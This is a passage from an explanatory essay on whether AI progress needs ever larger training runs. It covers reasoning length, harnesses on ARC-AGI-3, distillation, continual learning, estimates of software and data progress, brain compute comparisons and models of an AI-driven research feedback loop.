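We can't tell whether that forecast was right. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, credits major investments in pretraining as well as RL, but gives no compute figures.

GPT-5 wasn't an isolated case. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better training data was the likeliest explanation. His observation depends on outside estimates, because the companies publish so little, and it may have gone out of date within months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the strong results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in spring 2026. But Globaia reports that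 the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for the company's faster progress. Compute could still have contributed at its usual rate.

### Longer reasoning

A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so it can put more computation into an answer only by writing more. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP to answer in 10 tokens, and about a thousand times as much if it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. It also works from everything it has already written, so it can split a problem into parts, store intermediate results and go back to correct a mistake. It can also write many separate answers, and another program then picks the most common or the best.

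Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, measured the effect of more reasoning from charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in reasoning raised o1's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. Ord found that scores rose at similar rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for several OpenAI models on a puzzle benchmark, although they level off earlier for some models on some tests.

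Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older model it was probably built on. RL made the newer model somewhat better even when both wrote the same amount, but most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times longer. Earlier models gained less from longer reasoning because they hadn't learned to use it, so RL helped mainly by teaching the model to make good use of more inference compute.

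### Tools, harnesses and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A model normally works inside a harness, the surrounding program that passes it information, records what it has done and carries out its actions. The harness can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same private games, depending on the harness.

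The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With that harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

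| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter added 37 points without changing the model's parameters. More inference compute can't explain the gain, because Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on games it solved both with and without it. Astra also scored higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than it did without the adapter at maximum effort.

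OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

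Neither comparison means that a good harness can replace a better model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which news reports often compare, came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points, which is more than the adapter added. With settings much like the adapter's, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so the adapter helps partly by restoring conditions the model was trained for. The gain should be smaller for a model whose harness already suits it.

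With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the 99.9% result doesn't measure general human-level ability either. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

The way models get their tools has also changed since 2023. Toolformer had to be trained to use each tool. Astra wrote its own tools as it played in a third harness, which let it run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. Adding tools this way takes less work, but it depends more on how capable the model already is.

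### Distillation

In distillation, a developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker or smaller one, the student. The teacher answers many questions, usually with its reasoning written out. The developer removes the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute its teacher needed, according to Epoch AI.

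The student can lose other abilities in the process. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model got better at some knowledge and planning tasks and worse at many others. The Gemma model, from a different family, got worse at everything the researchers tested outside maths. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Test scores therefore probably exaggerate how much of the teacher's ability these models keep.

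Distillation also needs a teacher model, which has to be trained first. If a company trains a very large model, never releases it and uses it to teach a smaller one, outsiders will see only the smaller run. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's. If it should, some of the apparent progress without larger runs depended on larger runs that outsiders didn't see.

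Distillation is a way for companies behind the leaders to catch up. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a company that instantly understood a rival's methods would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile.

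### Continual learning

People get better at a job by doing it, but today's models usually don't, because their parameters stay fixed while they work. Continual learning would update the parameters during use. A model would attempt a task, get some feedback on how well it did, and adjust its parameters before the next one. Learning from a document would take roughly three times as much computation as reading it, which is practical for many purposes.

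Forgetting is a harder problem than cost. Cheng and colleagues found that training a model on one subject often lowered its scores on others, whether it learned by RL or by imitating a teacher. Updating a model after every task would constantly risk this, and the developer would have to keep checking that the model still worked properly. Feedback is also hard to get, because an employee's tasks rarely come with automatic grading.

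As of October 2026, there is little public evidence that any leading developer has solved these problems. For now, companies give models a memory made of text. OpenAI says ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, work this way, using saved reasoning and summaries. Models can learn quite a lot this way. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra worked out unfamiliar rules and recorded them in a compact notation that it made up. But it learned each game within a single session. A summary leaves things out, and it is unclear how well one could substitute for what an employee learns in a year.

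If continual learning worked, it would be harder to say whether AI needs larger training runs. A model could improve through millions of small updates, with no single large run, while its total training compute kept growing.

### More compute outside the largest run

Critics who doubt that these methods can replace larger runs point out that the methods themselves need more and more compute. In OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that raising it from 20% to 80%, as a hundredfold increase in reasoning compute did, would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Later models fit the same pattern. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.

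Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in training, the traditional step between GPT generations, is worth about as much as a thousandfold increase in reasoning. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as reasoning does for the same gain, a GPT-sized step through RL alone would take about a millionfold increase. Ord estimates that RL had already grown by about that much by November 2025, but because it started from almost nothing, this had at most doubled the total cost of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues.

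Another millionfold increase in RL compute would be impossible. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. At that level, increasing RL tenfold would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. Ord concludes that companies might get one or two more jumps from RL before further increases become too expensive. After that, they would have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

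Epoch AI agrees that gains from RL come largely through longer outputs, but regards the figure of 10,000 as weakly supported. Ord read it from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and RL methods have probably improved since. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of an older standard one. If leading models gained as much, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to about a hundredfold, but those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's. Epoch AI also notes that RL lets a model do some tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of reasoning, which a fixed exchange rate between RL and reasoning leaves out.

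Inference costs also fall quickly once a capability exists. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. At those rates, a task that at first cost a hundred times what customers would pay would become affordable in two to three years. Expensive reasoning could therefore delay the wide use of a new capability without preventing it.

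The bills may also be rising because models are taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute for the same task. An employer likewise pays more for a week's work than for an hour's at the same wage. In a related essay, Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. However, Epoch AI warns that there will probably be a shortage of compute for agents that work with very long records, which would raise the price of the best models.

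If the 100-billion-parameter model described above produced ten billion answers with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each, it would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's training run.

Research takes more of the compute budget than final training runs do. Josh You found in an October 2025 analysis for Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2025 at about $9 billion, up about 80% from about $5 billion the year before. That same year, OpenAI released a flagship model with a smaller training run than its predecessor's. Some of the research money went to finding out which post-training methods worked.

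We might expect companies that follow the leaders to skip many of these experiments and so put a larger share of their research spending into final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's final runs did take a larger share than OpenAI's, but that share falls to about 12% without its video models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Both companies spent most of their research compute on something other than the final runs, even though they could learn from published research and rivals' models. Developers have shown that they can improve AI for a while without a larger final run, but their stocks of chips were growing at the time, so we don't know how far the same methods would take them if those stocks stopped growing.

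## Can better software replace larger training runs?

If developers could no longer enlarge their training runs, they would need a hundredfold gain from software to match the benefit of a run a hundred times larger. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed in February 2026 that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. A hundredfold gain would take two years at 10× per year, 14 months at 50×, and more than six and a half years at 2×.

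Even a precise rate of software progress wouldn't settle the question, because the estimates come from years in which training runs were growing quickly. Some software improvements help mainly in large runs, so progress might slow if the runs stopped growing.

### How researchers estimate software progress

The simplest way to measure software progress is to pick a level of capability and compare how much training compute models needed to reach it in different years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores much higher on the MMLU exam questions. Ho compares this gain with the gain from extra compute alone in other GPT models, and estimates software progress at 2× to 5× per year.

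The method can give absurd results when there are only a few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho and colleagues used this equation:

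capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from each unit increase in ln(compute), and b is the quality of the software. In the paper, the three Llama families described earlier have an average k of 0.168, and b for the best models of each period rises by 0.297 per year. To get one year's gain from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln(compute) by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, which is about six times as much compute. The paper's central estimate of software progress is therefore 6× per year.

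The result depends heavily on k. Taking k from the Llama 2 family alone gives software progress of 4× per year, while taking it from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1× (no progress) to 50×. An earlier study by Ho and others, from 2024, estimated about 3× per year between 2012 and 2023, but it covered only pretraining. Ho's more recent guess of 10× is meant to include post-training too.

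Ho concedes that these estimates, including his own, have several weaknesses. Companies rarely publish their training compute, especially for post-training, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. The 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

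Ho still thinks that software progress probably makes training several times more efficient each year, because different ways of estimating it all give rapid rates. But these estimates rely on much of the same scarce data, and they are mostly based on the assumption that a new training technique saves the same factor of compute in a small run as in a large one. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates could all be wrong in the same way.

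### Gains that grow with the training run

At 10× per year, software would have improved a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs aren't that different. One possible explanation is that a few old innovations became more valuable as training runs grew.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, with the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the loss of a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much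 to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. In these experiments, the reducible loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. If a Transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match the improvement. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger.

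Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for leading training runs in 2023. They estimate that at that size, a developer using an LSTM needs 3,360 times as much compute as one using modern software. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between parameters and data, which also matters more in larger runs. Everything else they counted contributes a combined factor of only 2.6.

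They also tested smaller changes, such as new ways to normalise a network's internal values and represent word order. Most of these cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the savings overlapped. At the smallest scale, the separate gains, including the switch to Transformers, multiplied to 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×.

If this account is right, the usual estimates count some of the growth in training runs as software progress. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose researchers switched to Transformers in 2018 and made no further software improvements, while training runs grew until the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger. The usual method would still record a tenfold improvement in software after 2018.

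The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The largest runs used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate is for runs more than 10,000 times larger, and Grok 4's training run was another 40,000 times larger than those. When extrapolating that far, small errors in the slopes cause very large errors in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, they measured gains of 6.3× and 26× in the small experiments and extrapolated to more than 20,000× at about 10²³ FLOP. The later version extrapolates to a smaller run, but that explains only part of the difference between the two versions' estimates.

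Ho also points out that the pattern could change in larger runs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have done little such work on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Still, the finding that Transformers gain more from scale doesn't depend on the exact totals, and an earlier study of speech models found the same pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the paper may understate the effect, because it counts "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, as a constant twofold saving. Two other studies found savings of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the saving grew with the size of the run.

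### What if training runs stopped growing?

Cunningham and colleagues use A for software efficiency, T for training compute and C for the resulting capabilities. How much software could do on its own depends on how A and T combine. One simple possibility, in arbitrary units, is C = A × T, in which case better software increases the capabilities produced by a run of any size. Another is C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better software then helps only while A is less than T, so further software improvements require a larger run to be useful.

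| Software (A) | Training compute (T) | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the second row, software becomes ten times better while compute stays the same. Capabilities rise tenfold under the first formula and not at all under the second. But if software and compute both grow tenfold, as in the third row, the formulas give the same answer. AI's history looks much more like a move from the first row to the third, so we can't tell from the overall record which formula is closer to the truth.

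The real relationship is probably somewhere between the two. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that software efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or about 3.5× per year, if we count the growth in training runs. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, or about 1.9× per year. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the switch to Transformers. Without that switch or a similar discovery, progress at a fixed size would have been much slower.

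A company that stopped increasing the size of its largest training run today would keep the gains its current methods bring at that size. It would miss the extra gains those methods would have brought in larger runs, and it would have more trouble noticing some new methods because their advantage is smaller at the current size. Poor tuning can hide that a Transformer is twice as efficient as its rival, but a 100-fold advantage is obvious even in a badly tuned model.

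One reply is that software advances may help large runs most because researchers were looking for advances that would. They expected the next run to be several times larger, so they had little use for a method that stopped helping as models grew. If runs stopped growing, researchers would look for different methods, and past progress would be a poor guide to how many they would find. Forethought regards the slow progress at fixed compute as a reason to expect slow progress in future, but notes that the dependence of software gains on scale also makes the past weaker evidence about the future. Today's much larger runs may allow improvements that nobody could have found at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

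Ho is doubtful because he would expect researchers to have already found any large gains available at a fixed size. Universities have had reason to look for them because their budgets are small, and companies because small models are cheap to run. This makes it less likely that researchers have overlooked large gains in small runs. It is weaker evidence about runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, which only a few companies can afford and which those companies have so far kept enlarging.

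### Better algorithms or better data?

Scale-dependence doesn't easily explain the recent progress that came without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which he says has almost the same design and training setup but performs far better. Llama 2 learned from mostly random web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of artificial maths problems, computer code and questions, chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Companies also pay experts to write problems with worked solutions, and build copies of popular websites for models to practise on. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had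 revenue of about $1 billion.

Millidge says that his argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he suggests testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute, to see which change helps more. Patel and Han ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, and they trained models on the different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

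At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in training data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model recipes. The oldest data collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest collection's developers searched a far larger body of web text with a program trained to recognise pages that improve a model's performance.

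When Patel and Han changed the data and the recipe together, the saving was about 15-fold, or 1.57× per year. This is much less than the 44-fold saving we would get by multiplying the two separate factors, and much less than Ho's estimates for leading models.

The balance may differ in large runs. A small model can absorb only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large model can learn from much more, and a developer who discards most of the text may have to repeat the rest dozens of times. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering data becomes less useful as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Better recipes may also matter more than the experiment suggests, because many of them stop large runs from failing partway through, which small runs seldom do.

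The choice of test matters too. Models trained on the Pile, which contains scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based collection, probably because Patel and Han tested them on ordinary English questions. Gundlach and colleagues used other researchers' results to estimate data's contribution, and put it at no more than about 3×. We can therefore be fairly confident that data has been a large part of software progress, but not that it has been three times as important as everything else.

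If data is the main source of progress, it should be easier to improve AI without larger runs, since a developer can train on better data with the same compute. But most of the collections Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by selecting better pages. Developers can also use strong models to write new training data, but, as with distillation, someone has to train those models first. Or they can pay experts to create data for one skill after another. Millidge thinks this would be an extremely slow and expensive route to human-level AI, and he thinks the need for so much tailored data suggests that current models lack a central part of the human ability to learn.

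The rate of software progress at fixed compute matters a lot in practice. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its proponents note that software progress is about 3× per year. After six years at that rate, a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's software, which is more than Grok 4's run. At Patel and Han's 1.57× per year, it would match a run of only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. Their rate is probably too low for this purpose, because it comes from much smaller runs and leaves out RL and artificial data.

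### Does the brain show that much less compute is enough?

The human brain is the strongest evidence that human-level intelligence might need less compute than today's largest runs. It has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, connections through which brain cells signal one another. If each synapse handles one signal per second, and imitating the effect of a signal takes ten operations, the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 30.

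With 10,000 chips at the speed and price given earlier, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about four days and cost about $1.9 million. GPT-4's run was 20 times larger, if it used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4's was 500 times larger. People also learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years, while Meta trained its small Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens.

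Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concludes that a much more efficient learning algorithm exists but that nobody has found it yet. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has roughly the same structure throughout, which he takes to mean that it runs one general learning algorithm rather than a separate program for each skill. The brain's design also has to fit in the small human genome, and that design has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used their brains to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them comes close to matching its abilities.

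Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022, perhaps on a single gaming chip. He doesn't expect language models to get there through gradual improvement. In his essay on algorithmic progress, he estimates that, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He thinks researchers quickly get close to the limit of any one approach, and that very large gains require a new one. He says he has no experience training language models.

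The comparison between a human lifetime and a training run leaves out evolution. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a developer starts with random parameters and a learning method that people designed. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes of information, which is far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one, so evolution must have supplied something more like a learning algorithm than a finished set of parameters. Developers who found such an algorithm could reuse it in every training run, but finding it might take far more computation than the run itself.

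The figure for the brain is also very uncertain. If each synapse handles one signal every ten seconds, and imitating a signal takes one operation, the total is 10¹³ operations per second. With ten signals per second and 100 operations for each, it is 10¹⁷. Over 30 years, that gives between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations, and the upper figure is five times what was used to train GPT-4. Memory is a further problem for Byrnes's guess about a gaming chip. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times what such a chip holds, so his algorithm would have to work with far less stored information than the brain appears to have.

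The brain is good evidence that a more efficient algorithm is possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will find it, so forecasters can't use it to estimate a yearly rate of software progress. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. Several newer network designs roughly match the Transformer, but none has replaced it the way it replaced the LSTM.

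If someone found such an algorithm, large computing clusters would make its effects more sudden. Companies could immediately train it with hundreds of times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. If it kept improving with more computation, AI might pass through the human range very quickly, which is one reason Byrnes expects a sudden jump to superintelligence.

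## Would AI researchers remove the need for more compute?

If much better learning algorithms exist and people are slow to find them, AI systems might find them faster. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object that this doesn't follow, because each further improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the machines might run short of something other than intelligence, such as chips for experiments.

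Recent versions of the argument are about software. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and uses AI to do its research. The research makes AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, which make further improvements. In a March 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI had already taken over all AI research, and asked whether this loop would speed up or slow down. If it sped up, AI could improve enormously without larger training runs.

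### When does the loop speed up?

Each time software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on its chips. But the next doubling takes more research than the last, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

Which effect is stronger depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If r is 0.5, researchers must quadruple the total to double efficiency. Each doubling then takes four times as much research as the one before, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. In general, if the number of researchers doubles whenever efficiency does, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous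 one.

The table shows what this means if AI does all the research and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times more efficient.

| Return to research (r) | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0× | 2.0× | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4× | 1.2× | 25 years |
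| 1 | 2.0× | 1.0× | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8× | 0.9× | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.4× | 0.7× | 3.3 years |

If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time, about 3.4 years if r is 2. Since that can't happen, r must eventually fall as software approaches some physical limit.

A return below 1 can still produce a burst of rapid progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate the loop with three main inputs: the return to research, the distance to the limits of software, and the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. If that initial speed-up were tenfold, the first doubling would take about five weeks instead of a year. With a return of 0.8, each doubling would still take longer than the last, but the first ten would take only two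 and a half years in total.

Published estimates of r are mostly close to 1, where small errors matter most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate, which has a range of 1.07 to 3.21, comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025). They consider the evidence for returns above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain. These estimates also rely on records of human research, and AI researchers might have different strengths. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's essay complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

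### More researchers or better ones?

The simple loop treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His alternative treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some by AI and the rest by people. AI progress helps by extending AI to more of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and by letting each chip do more work on the tasks AI can already do, which he calls efficiency. He shows that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the amount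 of AI labour doesn't grow.

He estimates a return for each. For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given task falls, and gets about 2.5× per year. He measures research effort by staff numbers at leading companies, which have grown about 2.4× per year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that AI can't yet do. This gives a return of 3.45, far above what the loop needs.

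Both returns are above 1, but this is weak evidence because the inputs are so uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only efficiency was too slow. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The result depends above all on the rate of efficiency progress. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

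The capability estimate may be less reliable than its size suggests, because it assumes that the tasks AI can't do are simply the longer ones. Some research work, such as deciding which question is worth asking, may be hard for AI for other reasons, and progress on long programming tasks might not make AI better at it. If so, people would remain a bottleneck for longer than Tadepalli's figures imply.

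### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that AI has taken over research. They ask how much a small improvement in today's models speeds up the next one, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their calculation has three steps:

1. A model that scores one ECI point higher raises research effort by some fraction, x.
2. If the return to research is 1, that extra effort eventually makes software more efficient by the same fraction, x.
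3. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points, so the extra efficiency is worth about 6.5x points.

The original point therefore leads to another 6.5x points. If 6.5x is more than one, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates by itself. This requires x to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for progress to accelerate this way, switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

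Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close companies are from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, since AI would have had to speed up research about twelvefold to average 15% over the same 16 points.

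The return of 1 comes from assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If software efficiency instead grows tenfold per year, as Anson Ho has guessed, the return is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough.

But we can't change only the rate of software progress. At 6.5 ECI points per unit, a tenfold software gain each year would add 15 points per year by itself, while the best models have gained only about 14 points per year from software and compute together. A tenfold gain and 6.5 points per unit are therefore compatible only for periods when training compute barely grew.

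The threshold also equals the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor in research effort, divided by the number of ECI points that software adds per year. With research effort tripling each year, the numerator is 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that software adds about 7 points per year, which gives their threshold of 15%. On the lower estimate of compute's effect, based on families of Llama models, software adds about 9 points and the threshold is 12%. If software supplied all 14 points, the threshold would be 8%.

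Research effort may also be growing more than threefold per year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows fivefold per year and software still adds 7 points, the same progress takes more effort, so the threshold rises to about 23%. We don't know how much this matters, because companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

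The fourfold speed-up is the weakest number in the calculation. It is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain is about 4% per ECI point. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

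Even an accurate answer about engineering could overstate the effect on research. If AI makes people four times as fast at half of their work and doesn't help with the other half, they work only 1.6 times as fast overall, a gain of 3% per point. Also, the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is for Claude Opus 4.8.

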